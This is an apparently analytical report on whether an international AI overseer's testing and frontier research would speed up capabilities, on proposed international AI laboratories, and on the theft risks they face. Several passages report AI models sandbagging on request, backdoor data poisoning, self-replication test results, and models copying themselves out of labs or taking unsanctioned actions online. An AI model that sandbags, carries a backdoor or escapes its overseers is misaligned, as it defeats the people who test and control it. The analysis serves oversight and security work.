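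A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Hard public tests attract effort because companies like to announce that they have beaten them. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing. They thought evaluations were unlikely to advance the frontier directly, but warned that a numerical measure of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to create it. Without one, that person would find it hard to know whether a change had helped.

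The dispute over FrontierMath shows how easily a developer can gain access to a test of its own models. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to measure the most advanced models. OpenAI had paid for it, but their agreement barred Epoch from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which Epoch received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI claimed that o3 had scored 25 per cent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset, which had allowed it to test o3 in-house, and that Epoch had not yet verified the result independently. The economist Paul Romer quoted the comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* as part of what he called the collapse of the benchmark.

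According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set at the time of publication. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about this arrangement. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

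Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, according to a statement by Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu that appears with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He added that companies benefit from uncontaminated test sets, which is a fair point, since a company that trains on its test problems can no longer use them to tell how good its model is. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but nobody outside the company could check. A developer can also learn a lot from 250 worked solutions without training on them.

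If Epoch's test had covered biological weapons, the worked solutions would have been dangerous in themselves. An overseer with its own funds could avoid Epoch's arrangement, but its test might still leak during use, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep the test data private. Government testers have usually been fairly open. In November 2024 the British institute released dozens of evaluations as open source, and companies and governments now use its testing tools. The tools probably do little to advance frontier models, since developers already have plenty of similar software, but a published test of a dangerous skill is more likely to be useful to them.

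### Models built to show a dangerous trait

To test whether their methods can catch a deceptive model, inspectors need one that they know is deceptive. Researchers therefore use a small amount of doctored data to make an ordinary model deceptive, for example by training it to behave well until a particular phrase appears. This gives them a deceptive model, a method for producing the deception and some knowledge of how to detect it.

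The British institute worked with the AI company Anthropic on what the institute called the largest study of backdoor data poisoning to date. Data poisoning means slipping corrupted examples into the material on which a model trains, and a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the examples teach it. The study showed that even tiny corruptions can spread through training. Developers can use this finding to decide how carefully to screen their data, but saboteurs can also use it to work out how little they need to plant. The method could therefore do harm, but it does almost nothing to help anyone build a more capable model.

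Researchers can sometimes get the same information without creating a flawed model. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to underperform on tests deliberately (sandbagging) and found that they sometimes could. It had no evidence that models did this without being asked. The experiment gives inspectors an idea of what to look for and produces no altered weights that someone could steal.

Building a model with a dangerous skill is much riskier than building one with a bad disposition. A model that lies on command would be embarrassing if it escaped from the laboratory, but it could do little that other models cannot. The same institute tests whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, and success rates on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. If an overseer wanted a model with a near-perfect score to test containment methods on, its researchers would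 train one until it succeeded, and would then have the kind of model they were supposed to prevent.

### Alignment research and human feedback

Alignment research aims to produce training methods that make models do what people want. Paying customers also want models that do as they ask, so any developer can use these methods. The standard historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

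In RLHF, people compare several answers from a model and choose the best. Researchers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the original model to give answers people are more likely to prefer. Paul Christiano and others published a prototype in 2017, intending it as a step toward safer AI. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, Christiano later described it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

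OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, together with training on human-written examples of good answers, and called the result InstructGPT. This took about 0.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, judged by which answers people preferred, the same improvement would otherwise have needed more than 3,900 times the training compute. They considered this figure too optimistic because the method optimises for human preference. On three other language tests, the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, beat a GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the training compute. Many other tests showed little or no gain. The method seems to have made the model much easier to use while improving its knowledge and reasoning only unevenly.

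In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and enormous investment followed. Critics in the safety field blame RLHF for part of that investment. Its defenders reply that commercial developers would soon have found it anyway, that training on examples of good answers works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because anyone could chat with it in a browser. They also argue that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails.

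Davidson's figures somewhat weaken the second of these replies. On the preference measure, training on examples improved the model as much as using more than 30 times the compute would have, and RLHF then added the equivalent of a further increase of more than 130-fold. The reply that somebody else would have developed RLHF is stronger, but anyone making it still accepts that the method advanced the technology and disputes only by how long. That length of time can't be measured, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without RLHF. An overseer's alignment researchers could expect the same argument over any success they had, because it is difficult to make a model more obedient without making it more useful.

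Research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, usually called scalable oversight, can also make models more capable. One proposed aid is a verifier, a model trained to judge whether another model's answer is correct. In one experiment, a model produced 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a verifier picked the best. This improved results as much as using more than 26 times the training compute, although each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A later team had people mark every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, and the resulting verifier brought a further improvement equivalent to roughly eight times the compute. Such a verifier would be useful both to an inspector checking the work of a very capable AI and to a company selling answers to mathematics problems.

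### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely AI models' safety scores are related to their general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as reasoning, mathematics and medical knowledge. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the one dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between them. They then ranked the models by this score and by their scores on tests meant to measure safety, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. On this measure, 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, zero that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

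| Test | What a high score means | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (a test for scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
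| TAP | resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | does not merely repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, several of the safety tests mainly measured general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and training compute. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

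The study is often relevant to arguments about spillover, but it compared finished models with one another and did not test whether applying a safety method to a model makes it more capable. Larger models avoid more misconceptions, but teaching a model to avoid misconceptions does not necessarily make it more like a larger model. The figures do show that researchers can raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making the model generally better. If an overseer asked its laboratory to raise that score, or paid outside researchers to do so, the result might well be capability research.

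A target such as resistance to attacks would be safer, since more capable models are no better at it by default. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which tests' scores would rise with capability, and intuitive arguments were a poor guide. They recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test report how closely its scores follow capability. They could not assess several fields that matter to an inspector, such as detecting hidden backdoors, because these had no established benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

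The most capable models tested knew the most about biological weapons, so testers who find a better way to bring out that knowledge may often improve a model's other answers too. Sycophancy was also worse in the more capable models, so researchers who study faults of this kind will find small models less useful and will want access to the largest ones. If companies refuse, the researchers may ask the overseer to build its own.

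### Whether an overseer's contribution would matter

Later work has mostly reasoned about spillover without measuring it. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security. One respondent feared that research into how new capabilities emerge as models grow would advance dual-use capabilities, which serve both harmless and harmful ends, and so offset the benefit to safety. An overseer would want this research to help it predict dangers. The fear is plausible, though it is one person's opinion.

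One reply to these worries is that an overseer's research would be much smaller in scale than the developers' own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of companies deciding how fast to advance, assumes that a company at full speed devotes half of its compute to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. If an overseer had one hundredth of the compute that developers use for capability research, and its work was half as good at advancing capability as research designed for the purpose, it would speed up progress by about half a per cent, or two days a year. Catching one dangerous model before release would seem to justify that small speed-up.

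The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to compute, but the most important techniques described above required almost none. A small laboratory could therefore find the next such technique as easily as a large one. The harm would then depend on how long someone else would otherwise have taken to find it. With thousands of researchers at competing companies looking for the same thing, that is probably weeks or months, so the reply holds up reasonably well.

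Spillover also complicates any rule about how much safety research to do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies how to divide compute between safety and capability. It finds that committing to a constant rule sacrifices little when safety work does not also advance capability, at least for the technologies tested. Founders might want a treaty to set a fixed share for safety research because that is simple and easy to check, but this finding supports doing so only to the extent that they can keep spillover small.

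Under a halt, the overseer would be doing the only lawful research at the frontier, so it could not defend that research by arguing that someone else was about to publish the same technique. Those secretly breaking the agreement would have the strongest reason to want its discoveries.

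## When the overseer trains frontier models itself

A laboratory that tests other people's models advances AI capabilities mostly by accident. Several proposals go much further and would have an international body train some of the world's most capable AI systems. Most of their authors acknowledge the danger but disagree about who else should be allowed to build such systems and what would make the international body stop.

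### The proposals

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) separated research from regulation. Their regulator would set standards and perhaps monitor whether states met them, while two other bodies would do the research. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers a great deal of compute and access to companies' models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build powerful models and distribute them, to serve countries that commercial developers neglect and, more speculatively, to reward states for accepting rules.

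Ho and colleagues saw dangers in both the Safety Project and the Collaborative. Safety Project staff might copy a company's weights, clone a model from its answers or work out how to reproduce it. The paper suggested restricting membership, dividing up information and giving staff no more access than each task requires. Testers can often work through an ordinary online connection to the model. Researchers who study a model's inner workings do need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. The Collaborative was a harder case because its purpose was to spread powerful technology. An AI system able to protect countries from dangerous AI would probably be built from a very capable general model, which somebody could misuse. Ho and colleagues left open whether the Collaborative could balance spreading the technology against preventing misuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation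 Models* (2023) similarly warns that joint safety research could spread dangerous technology, and adds that leading companies might do less safety work of their own.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the boldest plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. It would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Its researchers would then try to build provably safe models that matched existing capabilities. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

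Hausenloy and colleagues described a specific way this could go wrong. One route to safer AI is to shrink the part of a system that nobody understands, by getting the same performance out of a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied that technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. Because successful safety research could be dangerous in this way, they wanted MAGIC to vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

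*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, would give the consortium more power. MAGIC would run a "kill switch" for emergencies and administer two limits on compute. Above the lower limit, developers would have to show evidence that their systems were safe. Above the higher one, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC could train models. Though exempt from the higher limit, MAGIC would also revise it as better techniques produced more capable models with the same compute.

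Miotti later helped write *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that separates these roles. It proposes that nobody develop superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, for 20 years. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he described a monitoring commission like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a separate Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which would do riskier research than private companies may do. The host objected that GUARD's discoveries would also serve harmful ends. Miotti agreed, and said that even a fully controllable system for chemistry and biology could help somebody design a new pathogen. He proposed military-grade security and selective release, with some results going only to participating governments.

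In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies rather than a single laboratory. They would be funded mostly with public money but independent of any one government. They would build defensive AI to protect humanity against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended it. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. They would share advances in capability with one another and keep them secret from everyone else. Bengio wanted the defensive systems to be more intelligent than the rogue ones, which somebody would probably build from the latest published research. The laboratories would therefore have to stay ahead of the published frontier to defend against them.

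The more recent plans are often called "CERN for AI", but they differ widely. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of countries it calls AI bridge powers could feasibly produce frontier models, and needs to do so for its members' sovereignty, economic growth and security. Such a partnership would compete with other developers and have no power to limit them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an inspection agency that is separate from an American-led partnership for developing AI. The agency would begin with evaluations and work up to auditing data centres. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* also separates a joint research laboratory from a monitoring agency, though it places both under one protocol. The trade publication PYMNTS describes a proposal for a joint laboratory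 that would borrow its operating rules from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens. The proposal closest to MAGIC is *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a forum proposal from 2026. An international organisation would control most of the compute used for frontier AI and coordinate the development done on it, and every participating state would keep the ability to halt dangerous work.

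### How studying the frontier becomes advancing it

A laboratory that intends only to study dangerous models can end up making them, even if nobody there ever decides to join a race.

The overseer's laboratory first needs a model to study. It could borrow one, but Ho and colleagues expected companies to resist giving outsiders enough access, since the weights are their most valuable property. If the companies refuse, the laboratory has to train its own, which means collecting data, hiring experienced engineers and learning the many practical tricks that developers do not publish. By the time its baseline model is as good as the companies' best, the laboratory is effectively a frontier developer, even though that was not its aim. The baseline also goes out of date as other developers advance. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and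 widely available. The laboratory therefore has to keep training new models to be able to warn governments about the next generation.

The research itself also creates demand for compute. To find out whether a new safety method still works on a larger model, somebody has to train one, and then the same question arises about the next size up. A cluster big enough for the largest run will also have spare time between runs, which researchers will want to use for experiments.

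Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC's exclusive resources and cutting-edge research to attract the best people. People who join for those reasons will not want to spend ten years re-examining one old model, just as good physicists would not have stayed in an idle explosives laboratory. MAGIC's staff would also sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving, and under a halt frontier work elsewhere would be illegal, so they would have to change careers if MAGIC stopped its own frontier research.

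The strongest pressure on the laboratory probably comes from its budget, because governments would join partly for what it produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expected its first results to be scientific, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Later, if its general-purpose systems proved controllable, they could automate a large share of paid work, and members would share the gains. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that such benefits were a reason for countries to accept the limits. Governments that had given up their own frontier AI would therefore expect these benefits. If the laboratory reported year after year that it could not prove the next step safe, they would have little to show their voters, and companies at home would ask for the limits to be lifted. The laboratory's managers would know that the treaty might depend on their results.

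A commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, as AI companies do, to make industry more willing to accept the plan. The plan itself does not include this. A laboratory that sold shares and subscriptions would have shareholders and would earn more from better models.

MAGIC's safeguard is the rule that it must stop when it cannot prove its models safe. But Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmatively that a system is safe, so if MAGIC applied the rule strictly today, it could never go beyond its baseline. *Taking control* already uses a softer standard than the original plan. It would let MAGIC build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. The people judging that evidence would have an interest in going ahead, because the researchers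 would want to run the next experiment and the leaders would want the benefits.

This drift is a prediction, since nobody has set up such a laboratory. The prediction is most convincing under a halt, when nobody else has new models to share. An overseer with secure access to other developers' models could keep testing those without training its own, so the prediction is least convincing in that case.

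### The same discovery in a race and under a halt

If the overseer's researchers discover a training technique two months before the developers would have, and someone leaks it during a race, the world loses only those two months. Spillover from testing is limited in the same way, to the time by which it speeds up the developers.

The benefit shrinks in the same way. When the overseer discovers that a technique makes models dangerous, it can warn governments only two months before the companies discover it too, which leaves little time to act. In a race, the overseer's frontier research is therefore likely to do little harm or good. A laboratory like the bridge powers' would start well behind and could not advance the frontier until it caught up. It could still make matters worse indirectly if the new competition led established developers to hurry.

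In a slower race, each discovery matters for longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would scale up gradually, taking perhaps a decade over development that might otherwise take a year. If independent rediscovery slowed in the same proportion, a two-month lead would become a twenty-month lead. That would make the overseer's warnings far more useful and its leaks far more harmful.

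Under a halt, developers would not discover a technique themselves until the halt ended or somebody broke it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes such a halt. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests monitoring training runs from 10²² FLOP and forbidding any above 10²⁴. A separate draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also restricts research. Its *Article VIII* covers work that would improve the methods for making frontier models or make AI development more efficient. Outsiders could not lawfully look for such improvements, so anything the overseer found would be new and would remain so while the halt lasted.

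Each discovery would widen the gap between what the overseer has and what others are allowed to have. The overseer would train larger models than anyone else could, and it would also know how to get more out of each operation. Under Miotti's plan, it would respond to these efficiency gains by lowering everyone else's limit, which would widen the gap again.

The gap between what the overseer's laboratory knew and what everyone else knew would matter most if the agreement collapsed. Without a laboratory, governments and companies would start again roughly from where they had stopped. If a laboratory had operated through a ten-year halt, they would first try to get hold of everything it had learned, and the countries whose scientists had worked there would have an enormous advantage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is mainly a ban, but one of its definitions covers development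 that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's international body, so that body could apparently authorise a laboratory later.

### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it decided to break its commitments. Miotti applied the idea to AI in the podcast interview. If a treaty limits the computing power in each data centre, monitors can calculate how long a violator would need to train a forbidden model with the chips it has. The violator would have to smuggle in more chips, and even then it might need years.

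That calculation assumes the violator has to build the model, but if the overseer already has one, the violator can steal it. Breakout time under a halt is therefore the time a violator needs to rebuild the overseer's lead or to steal it, whichever is shorter.

The figures in this example are invented. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The overseer has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using a secret method that makes each operation worth ten with public methods. A government that knows only the public methods therefore needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train an equally capable model. It can secretly gather 10,000 chips in six months, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together the chips perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations a day, so the training takes about 38 months. If one of the overseer's scientists passes on the method while the government is gathering its chips,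 the training takes about four months.

| Route (all figures invented) | Training compute needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Train with public methods | 10²⁷ FLOP | 44 months |
| Learn the secret method, then train | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months |
| Steal the weights (four months) and set the model up (one month) | none | 5 months |

A government that steals the overseer's model has a breakout time of five months. If the overseer had never gone beyond the limit, there would have been nothing to steal, and a government would have needed 44 months to reach this capability. If inspectors and member states need a year to detect a violation and act on it, the overseer's model has turned a comfortable safety margin into a shortfall of seven months.

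A bigger lead does not help the overseer against theft. If it trained a model ten times larger with the same method, rebuilding that model with the same hidden chips would take more than thirty years, but stealing it would still take about five months. Thieves would gain more for the same effort. Tighter control of chips also lengthens the time needed to rebuild a model but does very little about theft.

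Real theft times are much less certain than this. An attempt might succeed within a week or fail for years, so it would be better to estimate how long a capable intelligence service would need for an even chance of success. A government might also seize the building. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a neutral host country such as Singapore, which would keep the laboratory out of the great powers' hands, but the host's police could take the model within hours. The model would already be built, whereas Baruch thought a nation that seized an atomic plant might need 12 months to produce a bomb.

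### Whether a laboratory without rivals would stop

Supporters of a single laboratory have a good answer to many of these worries. Companies keep going because their competitors do, so a laboratory without competitors can stop. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that the cap on everyone else would let MAGIC study powerful AI without getting locked into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safer designs lose in a competitive market, because customers pay for usefulness, and internet access and more compute make a system both more useful and more dangerous. A monopoly could choose the safer design, and it could pause for two years without losing customers.

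The argument is weaker against a halt with no laboratory at all. The reason for a cap is that nobody, including an international staff, knows how to build such systems safely. Guards and isolated networks make theft harder, and careful managers make fewer mistakes, but neither would be enough to make the systems themselves safe. Supporters can reply that the laboratory would advance in small steps and stop when it no longer had evidence of safety. That safeguard depends on a standard of evidence that MAGIC's own researchers would help to apply.

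A monopoly would also concentrate power. Bengio warned in 2023 that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls them may hold excessive power. His *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) again lists concentrated power as one of three categories of catastrophic risk. He had earlier proposed having several laboratories at a similar level, so that if one produced a rogue AI or fell under a bad government, the others could counter it. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because central control might slow safety research, though they admitted that this would make security harder.

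Having several laboratories would weaken the main argument for having only one, because each would have to keep up with the others to maintain the balance of power. Bengio thinks slight competitive pressure between them would be good for research. The laboratories would also share their discoveries, so a thief could target the one with the worst security, and the breakout time would be that of the weakest laboratory. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* addresses the concentration of power differently, with off-switches that would prevent any single government from using the central organisation against the rest. But a state with a switch could threaten to use it whenever it wanted a larger share of the benefits.

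The people running a monopoly on frontier training would have their own reasons to continue it, including their careers, their prestige, the benefits they had promised, and the possibility of a rival that nobody had found yet. Bengio bases his case for defensive AI on the observation that regulation will never be foolproof. A director who wanted to train the next model could make the same point to the governing board every year, and no inspector could rule out a secret project somewhere in the world.

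Whether the laboratory can stop depends first on how well the halt is working. The argument that a monopoly can stop is most convincing when the monopoly is least needed. If inspectors can reliably find secret projects, the laboratory has no rivals and can stop without being overtaken, but it also has much less to defend against. If inspectors cannot find them reliably, the world needs defensive AI more, and the laboratory has to keep running to stay ahead.

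Even under a reliable halt, there would still be one good reason to have the laboratory: to learn how to end the halt safely. Whether that justifies training frontier models depends on whether researchers could learn the same things from smaller ones. Ho and colleagues thought that some research on models' inner workings might not need the latest systems. If most safety research can use models below the limit, an agreement like Scher's loses little by having no frontier laboratory. But if the important failures appear only in much more capable models, somebody will eventually have to build one under controlled conditions, and an international laboratory is probably a better place for that than a company in a race.

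It also matters who decides that the evidence of safety is good enough. Under GUARD, a separate commission could at least refuse, but MAGIC would be judging itself. Until outsiders have a test of safety they can apply, MAGIC's promise to stop would depend on the judgement of its own staff and of member governments waiting for results. Those governments would be more patient if narrow systems like AlphaFold could provide most of the benefits they are paying for, without a more capable general model.

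Stopping in time would not prevent theft, however. In the invented example, even if the overseer stopped all training on the day it finished its model, a thief would still get a copy five months later.

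## Leaks and theft from an international laboratory

Besides its own models, an overseer would have many other secrets to guard, and some of the smallest would be the hardest to protect.

### What a thief could take

The weights of a leading model are the obvious target. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which explains their value to a thief. Stealing them would save the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. To run the model, the thief would need only chips and its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which they might be able to work out from the weights.

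The size of a leading model, however, makes it harder to steal. The file takes up terabytes, and most of the people who use it never need to read all of it. They can work through software that makes copying difficult, and engineers can cap how fast data leaves the building. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than six years, but sending out a one-page description of a new training method would take less than a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

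Methods are much harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These end up in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Participants in a workshop held for the study said that the attention mechanism, used in almost all current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

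Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. A criminal gang would therefore prefer the weights, and a government with large data centres might prefer the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If an overseer's researchers kept up that pace through three years of a halt, a violator who learned their methods would need less than a twentieth of the compute required at the start to reach the same performance. A single laboratory would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry, but even half that pace would cut the compute to about a fifth.

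A thief who stole the overseer's test results could learn which dangerous skills a model has and which prompts get past its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can also draw on national security information that a government would not want rivals to see. Some of these secrets go out of date quickly, because a developer can fix a weakness once it knows about it. Such fixes do not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

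Developers would also give the overseer secrets, such as how they train their models, how many chips they have and how they guard their data centres. A rival company would pay for the training methods and chip counts, and a spy could use the security details to plan another theft. Developers whose secrets had leaked would then tell inspectors as little as they could.

### How secrets have got out before

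Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and naturalised British subject, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. The British had cleared him although he had been a communist in Germany, and the Americans accepted their assurance. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in January 1950, months after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of much the same design. The spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union a year or two, roughly the time that Lilienthal's consultants had guessed theory alone would save. Even though the wartime project was run by friendly governments under strict secrecy, each partner had to rely on the other's judgement of its own people.

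A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from URENCO while working for a subcontractor of its Dutch partner. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up URENCO to enrich uranium in centrifuges. The subcontractor, a Dutch engineering firm, had Khan translate German documents on the latest models. When he went home at the end of 1975, he had the designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts, and he used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An international AI overseer would also have subcontractors, for chips, cooling, software and translation, and technology stolen through any of them could spread well beyond the first recipient.

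Information gathered through the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) leaked to some of its own member governments. The Security Council created the commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation hard to dismiss. At the end of that year the Council replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be an inspector who visits a data centre to check a limit on compute and tells their own government whatever else they learn there.

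Outsiders have also broken into international agencies, though they obtained little in the known cases. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency said the details had been stolen from an old server no longer in use, and that it had no sign that confidential inspection data had been taken. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped a more serious attempt against the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW). It caught four Russian officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot of a hired car. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent from the Salisbury poisoning, for which Britain blamed Russia. Russia, itself a member state of the OPCW, denied wrongdoing.

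An AI model could also copy itself out of the laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a model that does this, or that sabotages research, as a form of insider threat. Government tests in 2026 led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted defences into five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker they should stop. It measured each attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, not counting equipment and access acquired earlier.

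| Level | What the defences should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | most opportunistic attempts by professionals | one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
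| SL4 | most standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level adds to the defences of the one below. At SL3, staff can access the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and two independent layers of security protect them. SL4 requires four layers, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must be stored on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

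RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels, SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the top two. Their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would keep everybody out to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

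### How far developers have got

In July 2025 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. The companies may have improved their security in between, or the two writers may have applied the standard differently. Both made overall judgements without inspecting the companies' defences.

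Most of the companies have not claimed that they can stop a determined state. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that design a new attack for the purpose, although the company expected to need protection against them later. The undated post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect against states, and expressed doubt that Anthropic would be ready in time.

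Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would put the weights in enclosures inside a network with no outside connections, and require two authorised people to be present at all times in the most sensitive rooms. They specify the buildings in some detail but are much less sure how to vet staff, because a company can't investigate applicants as a government can. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough.

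According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because several of RAND's interviewees said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Weights have also leaked in other ways. In 2023, a Meta language model's weights appeared online soon after the company began sharing them with approved researchers, much as an overseer would share weights with its member states.

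### What an agency with staff from rival states could reach

The SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to the American rules for top secret intelligence. Those rules depend on a government that can question an applicant's neighbours, read its intelligence agencies' files and prosecute anyone who lies. An international overseer has no such government. It could ask each member state to vet its own nationals, as the Americans let the British vet Fuchs, but a state that wanted to place a spy in the laboratory would then be responsible for vetting that spy.

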